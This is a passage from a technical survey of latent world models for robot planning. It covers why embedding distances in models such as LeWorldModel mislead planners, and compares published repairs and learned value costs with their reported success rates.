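A photograph of the finished task doesn't show what the robot must do along the way, such as open a drawer before putting a spoon in it or keep the arm away from a hot stove. It also doesn't show how hard to grip, how fast to move or what is inside a closed box.

*Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes tidying and rearranging objects as a test for robots, points out that a goal image also leaves open where objects it doesn't show should go. A robot given a photograph of an empty table could match it by putting the dishes in a cupboard or by pushing them onto the floor out of view. Several images from well-chosen angles would reduce the ambiguity, but V-JEPA 2-AC compares one frame from one camera.

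Someone also has to produce the photograph before the robot has done the task. This is easy in simulations like those of Zhou and colleagues, where a computer can render any state. For RoboJEPA's real trials, the researchers had to move the robot through a predefined motion, put the object in position by hand and record the result as the goal. That could be worthwhile in a factory that repeats one job under the same camera, since one photograph might be reused thousands of times. But a user who wanted a robot to set the table at home would first have to set it themselves and photograph it with the arm in view. Sundaresan and colleagues add that goal images are hard to reuse in a different environment.

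Photographs have an advantage over words because they don't depend on the robot's vocabulary. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions. It completed 53% of pick-and-place trials but never fully succeeded at lifting an object, possibly because verbs such as "lift" are rare in the data used to fine-tune it. Even so, Assran and colleagues consider V-JEPA 2-AC's reliance on image goals a limitation. They expect language to be more natural for many tasks outside the lab, and suggest training a model to map instructions into the same latent space as the photographs.

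## Where embedding distance misleads a planner: LeWorldModel

V-JEPA 2-AC measured distances in a latent space learned from more than a million hours of video. LeWorldModel (LeWM), the small model from the first section, also plans by distance to the goal embedding, using squared distance, but its encoder and predictor learn together from scratch. They train on pixels from recordings of one task, for a few hours on a single graphics card.

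On Push-T, Maes and colleagues measured 96% success for LeWM, against 92% for DINO-WM, and LeWM planned up to 48 times faster. But LeWM did worse than both rival world models on TwoRoom, the simplest task in the set, where a dot has to pass through a door to reach a point in the next room. The embeddings did contain the dot's position, which a linear readout recovered almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996). Several groups have since studied why LeWM's distances mislead the planner, and they have found more than one fault.

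### What SIGReg does and doesn't arrange

LeWM's training loss has two terms:

L = ||ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}||² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The first is the prediction error, with ẑ as the predicted embedding. The second, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularizer), prevents collapse to a single embedding by pushing a batch of embeddings, Z, toward a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Testing the shape of a 192-dimensional cloud directly is hard, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard bell curve. Using projections is justified by the Cramér–Wold theorem, which implies that the whole cloud has the target shape if its projections onto every direction match that curve.

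SIGReg controls the overall distribution of embeddings, but not which image gets which embedding. If the encoder swapped the embeddings of two images, the SIGReg score would stay the same, even if the swap put the embedding of the room's far corner next to that of the goal. The prediction term constrains how embeddings relate to each other, but only for frames one prediction step apart. Neither term compares images that are far apart in time, as a planner does when it measures the distance to a goal.

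The even spread may make embedding distance more misleading. The dot's two coordinates determine everything in a TwoRoom image, yet SIGReg pushes the embeddings of these images to fill 192 dimensions evenly. If it succeeded perfectly, the two directions from which a linear readout recovers the position would contribute on average 2/192, or about 1%, of the squared distance between two embeddings. The other 99% would come from more complicated functions of the same position. Maes and colleagues suspect a related problem, that it is hard for the encoder to match a high-dimensional Gaussian when the data vary in so few ways.

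### False basins far from the goal

In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) mapped LeWM's cost on TwoRoom. They placed the dot at 1,882 positions, encoded each image and computed the squared distance from its embedding to the goal's. The cost always formed a small basin around the goal. For one goal they examined closely, the rank correlation between cost and walking distance to the goal was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of it (1 would mean identical rankings), but −0.17 over the whole floor.

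Farther away there were false basins, regions with a much lower cost than their surroundings. In every failed episode the dot got trapped in one region. One of these episodes ended with the dot still 83 pixels from the goal, yet its position was among the 3% on the map with the lowest cost. This is worse than the wall with one door in the first section, where the cost did equal the true straight-line distance.

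With goals 25 steps away, success fell from 92% to 84% when the team replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, even though the simulator predicts more accurately. In 11 trials that the planner solved only with the learned predictor, the dot stopped beside the door when the planner used the simulator. The true cost rises there before it falls. A possible explanation, according to You and colleagues, is that prediction errors had made the cost of moving on look lower than it was.

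The team drew the embeddings as two-dimensional maps. Methods that preserve only each point's nearest neighbors reproduced the floor plan quite well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and distances in the rooms. A method that tries to preserve all distances folded the rooms over each other, and its correlation was only 0.32. The team concluded that the embeddings lie near a thin, curved sheet, or manifold. A straight line between nearby embeddings follows the sheet, but over longer distances it cuts across the gaps between folds.

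Maes and colleagues had measured a related property, temporal straightness, which is the average cosine similarity between one move, z_{t+1} − z_t, and the next. A value of 1 means the trajectory is a straight line. On Push-T, LeWM's trajectories became straighter during training, although no loss term required it, and ended up straighter than those of PLDM, a rival model with a term for smoothness over time. The researchers guess that this happens because SIGReg acts on each time step separately, which leaves the path through time free to straighten.

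Straight paths should make planning easier, because the distance to the end of a straight path shrinks with every step. Hu and colleagues describe a training method, temporal straightening, that penalizes local curvature for this reason. But a path that turns only slightly at each step can still double back. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between consecutive steps corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, so ten such turns in the same direction would reverse the path. In Push-T trials by You and colleagues, LeWM succeeded only 13% of the time when the goal was 100 steps away.

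### Shortest paths through recorded embeddings

If only short distances are reliable, a planner can build long ones out of them. The Neighborhood Graph Cost (NGC), You and colleagues' repair, works like this:

1. Encode 5,000 recorded images, each from a different episode.
2. Connect two embeddings if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbors, and use the distance between them as the length of the connection. If the graph is in several pieces, join them by the shortest available links.
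3. Compute the shortest path D_ij between every pair of points v_i and v_j.
4. During planning, attach the goal embedding g and each imagined final embedding q to their four nearest points, and take the cheapest of the 16 combinations:

C(q, g) = min over i, j of [ ||q − v_i|| + D_ij + ||v_j − g|| ]

When q and g are already in each other's neighborhood, NGC uses the plain distance between them.

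Suppose the embeddings lie along a U that runs from the goal at (0,0) up to (0,4), across to (3,4) and down to (3,0). The far end is only 3 from the goal in a straight line, which is closer than either corner, so it forms a false basin. If there is a recorded point at every unit along the U, and two points are connected only when each is among the other's two nearest neighbors, the shortest path from the far end to the goal has length 11, which correctly makes the far end the farthest point from the goal.

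NGC leaves the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. You and colleagues compared the two costs on 300 pairs of start and goal for each task and distance:

| Task | Steps to the goal | Squared distance | NGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 25 | 100% | 99% |
| Reacher | 100 | 81% | 100% |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 25 | 48% | 58% |
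| Cube | 100 | 35% | 51% |
| Push-T | 25 | 91% | 91% |
| Push-T | 100 | 13% | 28% |

More search could not replace NGC. Quadrupling the number of candidates raised the success rate with squared distance by at most 3.2 percentage points, whereas NGC lengthened a search by at most 7%. NGC might have helped merely by penalizing imagined embeddings unlike any in the recordings, which the search could otherwise exploit. To test this, the team kept the attachment to recorded points but replaced the graph path between those points with a straight line. Success at the farthest TwoRoom goals was then 41%, so most of the gain came from following the graph.

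The graph has to be dense enough. If the U had recorded points only at its ends and corners, the two ends would be mutual neighbors and the path between them would shrink from 11 to 3. The same thing happened on TwoRoom, where one graph had two connections that crossed the wall. The planner solved only 16% of the trials whose shortest path used those connections, against 96% of the others in that set. Every test also used starts and goals from the same recordings that trained the model, so how NGC handles unfamiliar scenes is unknown.

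Even with exact predictions, NGC reached only 74% on Cube and 36% on Push-T at 100 steps. You et al. point to contact as a likely reason. A gripper a few millimeters from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. If the encoder places these two states next to each other, no path between neighbors will separate them.

### Directions that are mostly noise

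Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, blame SIGReg more directly. It requires the same variance in every direction, so directions the encoder has no useful information for are filled with noise.

Their method estimates how noisy each direction is. Suppose that along one direction the next value is λ times the current value plus random noise. SIGReg keeps the variance at 1 at every step, so λ² plus the variance of the noise must equal 1, and the noise must have variance 1 − λ². If λ is 0.99, the noise is 0.02 and the next value is almost certain. If λ is 0.1, the noise is 0.99 and the current value says almost nothing about the next. For all directions together, the matrix A replaces λ:

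z' = A z + noise, with noise covariance I − AAᵀ

Jang and Ryoo fit the matrix A to recorded trajectories, up to four steps ahead, without using the actions. They restrict A to normal matrices, for which AAᵀ = AᵀA, so that the same directions stay the least noisy however many steps the planner looks ahead. The planner then keeps the k least noisy directions and measures distance only along those.

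In a harder setting, with goals 50 steps away and rollouts twice as long as usual, success rose from 60% to 96.7% on TwoRoom, from 42% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze, and by 15.3 points in a larger maze. Each figure comes from only 50 start and goal pairs, but the gains in the first two tasks are far too large to be due to chance. Keeping k random directions gave no comparable gain. A trained estimate of the number of steps between two embeddings did about as well on average as the projection, which needs no step counts.

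The method depends on the structure that SIGReg creates. When the researchers retrained LeWM on TwoRoom without a regularizer and prevented collapse another way, the projection brought no improvement. With an unconstrained matrix instead of a normal one, success was 82% on TwoRoom and stayed at 42% in the U-shaped maze.

On TwoRoom, the dot's position determines the whole image, so it also determines the values along the "noisy" directions. Those values may swing back and forth so sharply as the dot moves that they appear random in a linear fit. If so, Jang and Ryoo's noisy directions and You and colleagues' folds may be partly the same thing, which would explain why both repairs help so much on this task.

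The projection helped little on manipulation tasks. On Push-T the planner needed every direction, and on Cube the least noisy directions did no better than random ones. A probe of the Cube embeddings suggests why a small k is risky. The 32 least noisy directions gave the cube's horizontal position almost exactly but contained nothing about its height or the gripper's opening, so a planner that used only those directions could not tell a lifted cube from one on the table. Jang and Ryoo chose k by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest planning success on a validation set.

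### State that hardly changes the distance

An embedding can contain an object's position and orientation without either affecting the cost. Hu and colleagues explain this using the metric leverage of a direction, which they define as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings. This equals twice the variance along that direction. A readout can compensate for low variance by scaling the direction up, but the distance uses every direction unscaled.

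Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the hand's position, ranging from −10 to 10, and one for a block's angle, ranging from −0.1 to 0.1. A readout can recover the angle exactly by multiplying the second number by 100. But if the planner minimizes squared distance in the embedding, a hand position that is off by 1 adds 1 to that distance, while a block angle that is off by half its range adds only 0.01. The planner will therefore accept a badly turned block to correct a tiny error in the hand's position.

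Their repair, SCALE (State-Calibrated Latent Embeddings), adds a third term to LeWM's loss. At each training step it draws 4,096 pairs of frames, half from the same short clip and half from different episodes. For each pair it computes the squared distance between the embeddings, x, and the squared distance between the true states, y, such as the positions and angles that the simulator recorded. The new term is

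L_corr = 1 − correlation(x, y)

which is zero when the two sets of distances rise and fall in perfect proportion.

As a control, the team trained a version called Aux with the same state information, but here a small network had to read the state from the embedding. This makes the state easy to decode without requiring the state to affect embedding distances. The table shows the rank correlation between embedding distance and state distance, followed by planning success averaged over five search budgets with iCEM, a refined version of CEM.

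| Task | Correlation: LeWM | Aux | SCALE | Success: LeWM | Aux | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

TwoRoom supports the theory best, because Aux barely helped there and SCALE added ten points. Push-T doesn't support it, because Aux did slightly better than SCALE even though SCALE greatly improved the correlation and Aux left it almost unchanged. All the goals were 25 steps away, and at that range LeWM's distance is already a good guide on Push-T, so better long-range distances could help little.

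SCALE also has a limit that these short trials hardly show. On TwoRoom the "state" is the dot's coordinates, so distances in a perfectly calibrated embedding would match straight-line distances, which ignore the wall. The planner planned 25 steps ahead, usually far enough to get past the door. With goals 75 steps away, straight-line distance would mislead it again, while NGC's paths go through the door because the recorded dots did.

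### A two-centimeter tolerance

An embedding may also encode a quantity too coarsely to be useful. *Supervise What Decides Success* tests LeWM on a cube-stacking task in which a trial succeeds only if the hand ends within 2 cm of its goal and the cube within 4 cm. A linear readout of the hand's position from LeWM's embedding had a median error of 3.2 cm. Three larger pretrained encoders also missed the 2 cm tolerance, including V-JEPA 2 with an error of 4.0 cm.

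The proposed repair takes its training targets from the success criterion. For each quantity p that decides success, a linear readout W has to recover p from both the actual and the predicted embedding, and training adds the errors to the usual loss:

||W z_t − p_t||² + ||W ẑ_t − p_t||²

Using the same readout for predicted and actual embeddings matters because the planner compares a predicted embedding with the goal's actual embedding. After training, W is discarded and the planner goes back to plain squared distance. Supervising the hand reduced its readout error to 0.14 cm.

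Planning also improved, but by less. Over 2,000 trials per task, supervising every quantity in the criterion raised success by 5.1 points on stacking, 3.5 on Push-T and 3.4 on Cube. It made no significant difference on coffee pod insertion, although supervising the pod alone added 3.9 points. The exact sizes of these gains are unreliable, because each comparison used a single training run and the gain on stacking ranged from 1.4 to 11.4 points across five differently trained models.

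Supervising only part of the criterion can hurt planning on the rest. When the hand was the only target, stacking trials that only required moving the hand improved by 5.9 points, but trials that required moving the cube got worse by 8.2. Supervising the cube alone had the opposite effect. A better readout doesn't guarantee better planning either. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the readout improved but the success rate fell. This fits Hu and colleagues' distinction between whether an embedding contains a quantity and how much weight that quantity has in the distance.

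### When little of the image responds to actions

In the cases so far, the embedding contained the relevant state at least roughly. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, found scenes where it did not. In their top-down benchmark, SLIM, a small disc has to reach a zone or push one of several small objects into it. LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. No probe could recover the position of the disc or the objects, and the predictor did no better than copying the current embedding forward. Every candidate plan therefore had nearly the same cost.

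On Push-T, the block is large and moves whenever the agent touches it. On SLIM, the disc seldom hits anything, and under random actions an object moves about one twenty-fourth as far as the Push-T block. An encoder that leaves out everything movable then has only slightly more prediction error from the omission, and its embeddings are very easy to predict. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, since differences between scenes, such as colors and layout, can provide the variance it requires.

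Changing the simulator so that more of the image responded to actions raised LeWM's success from 0.5% to 53%. Doubling the radius of the objects changed nothing, so their size was not the cause of the low success rate.

Strohm and colleagues repaired the encoder with an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network, h, sees two consecutive embeddings and has to work out which action led from one to the other:

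||h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t||² + ||h(z_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − a_t||²

It can't do this if the embeddings omit the disc. The second term applies the same test to the predicted embedding and trains the predictor but not the encoder. The extra network is discarded before planning, as with the success-criterion loss.

Average success rose from 0.3% to 35%. The disc reached its zone in 99% of the trials without pushing, but pushing succeeded in only 24% of medium trials, 16% of hard ones and none of the hardest. The 24% is weak evidence of skill, because always moving in the single best direction, chosen in hindsight, solved 20% of medium trials. The 16% is stronger evidence, because the same strategy solved no hard trials. Training on shuffled actions left success at 0.3%. Success reached 29% with the encoder's term alone and 1% with the predictor's term alone, so the improvement came mostly from what the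 encoder learned to keep.

### Retraining and privileged state

A new cost can reweight or reroute what an embedding contains, but it can't restore what the encoder left out, so some of the repairs require retraining. Some also require privileged state, meaning exact positions or angles that a simulator provides but a camera doesn't.

| Repair | What needs training | Information beyond images |
|---|---|---|
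| NGC | Nothing | None |
| Latent projection | Only the matrix A | The order of the frames, and trial runs to choose k |
| SCALE | Encoder and predictor | Privileged state, during training |
| Success-criterion losses | Encoder and predictor, or the predictor alone if the encoder is frozen | The quantities in the criterion, during training |
| Inverse-dynamics loss | Encoder and predictor | Recorded actions, which LeWM already uses |

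A simulator provides privileged state directly. On a real robot, joint sensors can give the hand's position, but finding a cube's position would require motion capture or a separate estimator. The success criterion must also consist of measurable quantities, and *Supervise What Decides Success* leaves open what to supervise when success means something like a firm grasp.

Squared distance and the distances that NGC, SCALE and the projection use instead have another limitation. They are symmetric, so the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. Contact often makes one direction harder than the other. An agent that can only push may move a block into a corner in one stroke but need many more to get it out, if it can at all.

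## Learning the remaining cost to the goal: value-guided JEPA

A network can learn from recorded trajectories how many steps the agent still needs to reach the goal, which the repairs to LeWorldModel's distances don't estimate. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the number of steps between the two states. The planner still minimizes embedding distance, but if training works, two points on opposite sides of a wall will have embeddings far apart because the route through the door is long.

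### The reaching cost and its lopsided loss

The method starts from a reaching cost, which charges 1 for every step at which the agent is not at the goal:

C(s, a, g) = 1 if s ≠ g, and 0 if s = g

The cost-to-go is then the number of steps left. The data needs no labels, because any recorded state can serve as a goal. Destrade and colleagues used the last state of each trajectory and states drawn at random from the training data as goals.

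The value function is the distance with its sign reversed, V(s, g) = −||E(s) − E(g)||. For a recorded step from s to s′, the loss is:

x = −C(s, a, g) + γ V(s′, g) − V(s, g)

L = |τ − 1(x < 0)| x²

The first two terms of x form the target, which is the cost of this step plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using the next state's estimate in the target is bootstrapping, which LeCun's 2022 critic lacked. The expression 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so the squared error has a weight of τ when the target is better than the current estimate and 1 − τ when it is worse.

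The loss comes from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine designed for learning from a fixed set of recordings in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). The Bellman recursion needs the best action in each state, but the recordings contain only the actions that somebody took. A network's estimates for untried actions are unreliable, and choosing the action with the best estimate tends to select one that is overestimated. IQL avoids evaluating untried actions. It uses the unequal weights to shift its estimates towards the best recorded outcomes, a technique called expectile regression.

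Suppose the recordings pass through one state twice. One continuation gives a target of 10 steps to the goal and the other, which wandered, gives 30. With τ = 0.8, the penalties are:

| Estimated steps | Penalty from the 10-step target | Penalty from the 30-step target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 × 10² = 80 | 0.2 × 10² = 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 0.8 × 4² = 12.8 | 0.2 × 16² = 51.2 | 64 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 × 20² = 80 | 80 |

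The best estimate is 14. With τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and the best estimate is the average, 20. With τ = 0.95, the best estimate is 11, and as τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches 10, the length of the shortest route in the data.

In theory, τ should therefore be as close to 1 as possible, but Destrade and colleagues found that training became unstable when it was too close. They used 0.8 for ordinary distance and 0.6 for the version described next. In the example, 0.6 gives an estimate of 18, which is closer to the average route than to the best one.

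### Distances that depend on direction

A quasimetric is like an ordinary distance, except that the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved that every optimal cost of reaching goals is a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some environment. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore rules out many incorrect cost functions without ruling out the optimal one.

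One way to build such a network appears in Sommer and Schilling (2026), *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*:

d(z, g) = ||u(z) − u(g)|| + max over j of max(0, v_j(g) − v_j(z))

Here u and v are learned functions of the embedding. Suppose u gives horizontal position and v has a single output, height. The distance from the valley to a hilltop 3 units across and 5 units up is 3 + 5 = 8, while the distance back down is 3 + 0 = 3. Destrade and colleagues used a different formula for the same purpose.

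Wang and colleagues measured how much the asymmetry matters in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car must climb a hill against gravity. They trained one model with a quasimetric and one with a symmetric distance, using the same objective. When the goal was the hilltop, both models scored about 96 on a scale where perfect control scores 100. Over nine varied goals, the quasimetric model scored 86 and the symmetric model 73.

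Kobanda and Radji (2026) show in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces* that a JEPA's own score, or energy, is also a quasimetric under certain conditions. They define the energy from x to y as the least total effort over all permitted paths from x to y, and assume that any movement takes at least some fixed effort per unit of distance. The key step in the proof is that joining the best path from x to y to the best path from y to z gives a permitted path from x to z, so the best path from x to z can't take more effort than the two together. Their term for this is "intrinsic energy", which is unrelated to the intrinsic-cost module in LeCun's design.

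The theorem applies only when the energy is a least effort, and ordinary JEPA training doesn't make it one. LeWorldModel's squared distance breaks the rule that a detour can't total less than the direct route. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from end to end is 4, but the two halves add up to only 2. Kobanda and Radji also prove that if some routes are one-way, no symmetric energy can be finite for exactly those pairs where the second state is reachable from the first. Their theorem specifies which form a cost should have, but they ran no experiments to measure how much a planner gains from it.

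### Two walls and a maze

Destrade and colleagues tested their encoders with an MPPI planner in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent has to reach a goal on the other side of a wall with a door, and the positions of the wall and door vary. Training used 1,000 random trajectories in images 64 pixels wide, with steps averaging one pixel in one version and two in the other. In the second, the agent has inertia as it moves through a maze, so its velocity matters as well as its position. The test mazes had layouts that were not in the training data.

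| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss (pred_VCReg) | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| IQL loss, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| IQL loss, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| IQL and prediction losses, ordinary distance | 55% | 75% | 49% |
| IQL and prediction losses, quasimetric | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The prediction-trained baseline includes a regularizer, VCReg, that keeps the embeddings varied. In the second and third rows, the team trained the encoder with the IQL loss alone and then trained a predictor for it.

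The quasimetric version did best in every test. Its lead over the baseline is convincing on the wall tasks, where each figure comes from 200 trials, but in the maze the lead is about seven extra successes in 80 trials, which could be chance. Its lead over ordinary distance on the wall tasks can't come from costs that differ by direction, since the agent can move either way equally easily. The team attributes this lead to the quasimetric making the network more expressive, which helps training.

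Training on both losses at once was worse than using the IQL loss alone, and with the quasimetric it did worse than the baseline in two of the three settings. The paper gives no reason. A plausible one is that the losses conflict, because embeddings that are easy to predict may not be spaced by travel time. But using one encoder for prediction and another for the cost didn't help either. Success on the small-step wall was 60%, slightly below the 63% for a single encoder trained with IQL.

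### Distant goals and lucky outcomes

Destrade and colleagues think their learned values are probably accurate for nearby states and poor for distant ones. One reason is that training requires combinations of a state, its successor and a goal, and the recordings sparsely cover those in which the state and goal are far apart.

The other reason is the discount factor. A goal n steps away has a discounted cost of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.93, the value used for the quasimetric, this cost is 7.4 for 10 steps, 13.9 for 50 and 14.3 for 100. Moving from 51 steps away to 50 lowers the cost by less than 0.03, so a very small error in the network can hide the improvement. A larger γ would spread these costs out, but setting γ too close to 1 also made training unstable.

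Distant goals cause problems even without discounting. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an agent on a line that picks its next step by comparing the estimated values on its left and right. The analysis assumes that errors grow in proportion to the distance from the goal. If the typical error is 10%, the agent chooses wrongly, according to the paper's formula, 0.3% of the time when the goal is 5 steps away and 39% of the time when it is 50 steps away. A planner has an advantage over this agent because its rollouts end many steps apart, so the true values it compares differ more. Destrade and colleagues suggest going further, with a hierarchy of latent spaces whose higher levels represent longer movements.

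The loss is also biased in random environments. For example, suppose the next step from a state leads straight to the goal half the time and otherwise to a place 10 steps from it. The true expected cost is 1 + 5 = 6. With τ = 0.8 and no discount, the loss gives the good outcome four times the weight of the bad one, so the learned cost is 1 + 2 = 3. A planner would then choose this state over one that is always 4 steps from the goal.

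Kostrikov and colleagues avoided the problem by training a second function that averages over the outcomes of each action, so that the unequal weights apply only to the choice of action. The losses in the JEPA work and in *HIQL* leave out actions, and Park and colleagues explain that this treats all randomness as if the agent controlled it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) makes the same simplification and reports that it performs well in practice. How much the problem affects JEPA planners is unknown, because Destrade and colleagues left random environments to future work.

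### A separate cost network on a frozen model

When the cost is built into the encoder, a new cost requires a new encoder and a new predictor. Sommer and Schilling instead freeze a trained world model and add a critic, a small network that takes the current and goal embeddings and estimates the number of steps between them. They train the critic on recorded embeddings with a variant of the IQL loss that is much more asymmetric than the one in the JEPA work, giving errors towards shorter routes a weight of 0.97 during initial training.

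They justify the extra network with a theorem that accurate prediction alone doesn't determine which of two goals is closer in the latent space. Suppose the current embedding is (0, 0) and two goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). An encoder that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 moves the first goal to (10, 0), so the second is now closer. The predictor can undo the stretch before each prediction and reapply it afterwards, so its accuracy doesn't change. LeWorldModel's regularizer prevents this particular stretch by fixing the variance in every direction, but still allows nonlinear rearrangements.

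The table shows results with LeWorldModel as the frozen model. The first two columns of results use CEM and differ only in the cost. The last column shows RP1, which replaces CEM with a trained network that revises a single plan eight times, using the critic's score and slope.

| Task | CEM, squared distance | CEM, critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13% | 73% | 99% |
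| Reacher, loose tolerance | 99% | 88% | 100% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80% | 63% | 95% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74% | 80% | 93% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58% | 78% | 85% |

The Cube success rates are inflated, because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the 25-step trials and 45% of the 100-step trials. The critic still clearly helped on Cube and TwoRoom, but it didn't fully solve the problem of distant goals. With PLDM as the world model, CEM solved about half of the 100-step TwoRoom trials under either cost.

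On Reacher, the critic made CEM worse. RP1 did well there with a learned critic, so the critic must provide useful guidance. CEM probably did worse because it tries 9,000 rollouts per decision and finds endpoints that the critic scores too favorably, while RP1 uses only nine and can learn when to discount the critic's slope. RP1's training used no new interaction with the environment, but Sommer and Schilling chose among its saved versions by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each setting, which was help that CEM did not have.

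### Counting steps in demonstrations

If the recordings show competent behavior, a cost can be learned directly from step counts, without bootstrapping. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) adds such a cost to LeWorldModel and trains the two together. For frames i and j of the same demonstration, the cost from i to j is trained to equal j − i, the number of steps between them. For frames from different demonstrations, a penalty keeps the cost above a margin. The margin is a guess, since the second state may be close to the first.

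A demonstration's length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest route. The error is small if an expert takes 12 steps where 10 would do, but a random trajectory might take 200, and the cost would be trained to predict 200. This method therefore depends on good demonstrations, whereas IQL was designed to extract short routes from poor data.

On Push-T, the learned cost ranked pairs of frames by their separation in time better than embedding distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79. But with the same encoder, predictor and search, planning succeeded 69% of the time with the learned cost and 86% with embedding distance. Nearly all the failures came after the agent had touched the block, when it had to get the position and angle exactly right. Using the learned cost far from the block and embedding distance close to it gave 78% success, still below embedding distance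 alone.

Bai and Xiong therefore plan with the learned cost on TwoRoom and Reacher, and with plain distance on Push-T and Cube. On Cube, training on step counts still raised success from 68% to 82%, because it improved the embeddings that plain distance compares. The gain on Reacher was only one point and depended on how the planner added up the cost. When the planner counted only the cost at the end of the rollout, the learned cost reached 74% in one run, compared with 86% for the original LeWorldModel. Sommer and Schilling's critic also did worse than distance on Reacher with CEM, so learned step counts seem to be a poor terminal cost for that task, where distances are already reliable and success depends on precision.

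Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, require even less from the data. They train a small network on frozen LeWorldModel embeddings only to order distances correctly, so that of two later frames, the one further away in time has the larger distance. Across four tasks with mostly distant goals, average success rose from 33% to 63%. At the longest separations tested in a four-room environment, plain distance identified the frame closer in time to the goal 50.3% of the time, about chance, compared with 61.5% for the new distance.

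That modest improvement in ranking came with a large gain in planning success, from 41% to 79% in that environment. The distance is symmetric, so the gain didn't require a quasimetric. In Bai and Xiong's tests on Push-T, by contrast, replacing the directed cost with a symmetric one lowered success from 69% to 55%. Success also depends on how the planner applies the cost. On Cube, Yu and Ye got 4% success when they averaged the cost over the whole rollout and 63% when they scored only the last state. Averaging probably did worse because reaching for the cube takes steps that still look far from the goal.

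### One task or many goals

Maes and colleagues want LeWorldModel to be a general model, not tied to one task. A value function seems to give up that generality, since it estimates the cost of one task. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* that their planner, PLDM, needs only a new cost formula for a new task. For instance, when they reversed the sign of the cost, the agent avoided a state instead of seeking it, with no retraining.

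These value functions take the goal as an input, so one training run covers every goal that an image can show. All the planning results above come from varied pairs of start and goal. Having many goals also makes learning easier in one respect, because the cost must then be a quasimetric. Wang and colleagues note that the value function for a single fixed goal can have any shape.

This answers the objection for new goals in a familiar environment, but new environments are harder. Sobal and colleagues tested HILP, a method whose embedding distances also approximate step counts. In two rooms with a fixed wall, HILP reached every goal and PLDM reached 34%, even though no recorded trajectory went through the door. In mazes with new layouts, HILP and four other goal-reaching methods did poorly, and only PLDM did well. But those five methods act through a trained policy and don't plan. Destrade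 and colleagues also tested new maze layouts, and the quasimetric cost did at least as well as the prediction-trained baseline, so planning may preserve some of the flexibility.

If a critic trained on frozen embeddings works poorly, a user can discard it and keep the world model. But the critic has to be retrained for each environment and world model, and RP1's planning network also has to be retrained for each goal distance.

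Choosing the reaching cost also means choosing a task. This cost counts steps, so a fast route past a heater gets a lower cost than a slow one around it. The user could add a running cost for heat, but that would cover only the steps inside the rollout. The learned terminal cost would still omit any heat beyond the planning horizon.

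## Fitting the cost to the planner's own successes and failures

Most of the learned costs so far came from data recorded before any planning. A planner also produces data whenever it runs, and every run ends in success or failure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos used such runs to correct a latent cost while keeping the encoder and world model frozen. They first start the planner close to the goal, where plain embedding distance works, then retrain the cost on the results and start the planner from farther away.

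### Mapping the raw cost

The tests used two simulated environments. In DotWall, a ball has to pass through a doorway in a wall between two rooms. In PointMaze, it has to follow a U-shaped corridor. A pretrained image encoder, I-JEPA, turns each image into 256 patch embeddings of 1,280 numbers each. The raw cost is the mean squared difference between the last predicted embeddings and those of a goal image. The planner searches with CEM, executes one action and replans.

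To examine the cost separately from prediction errors, Mylonas and Spyropoulos placed the ball at every legal position, encoded a picture of each, and mapped the raw cost for one goal at a time. The cost was low near the goal. Farther away, it could be too low at a position that looked similar to the goal but was on the wrong side of the wall, or fail to fall as the ball moved towards the doorway. Maps made with DINOv2 had similar faults, and which encoder did worse depended on the goal.

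### Ranking observations by time

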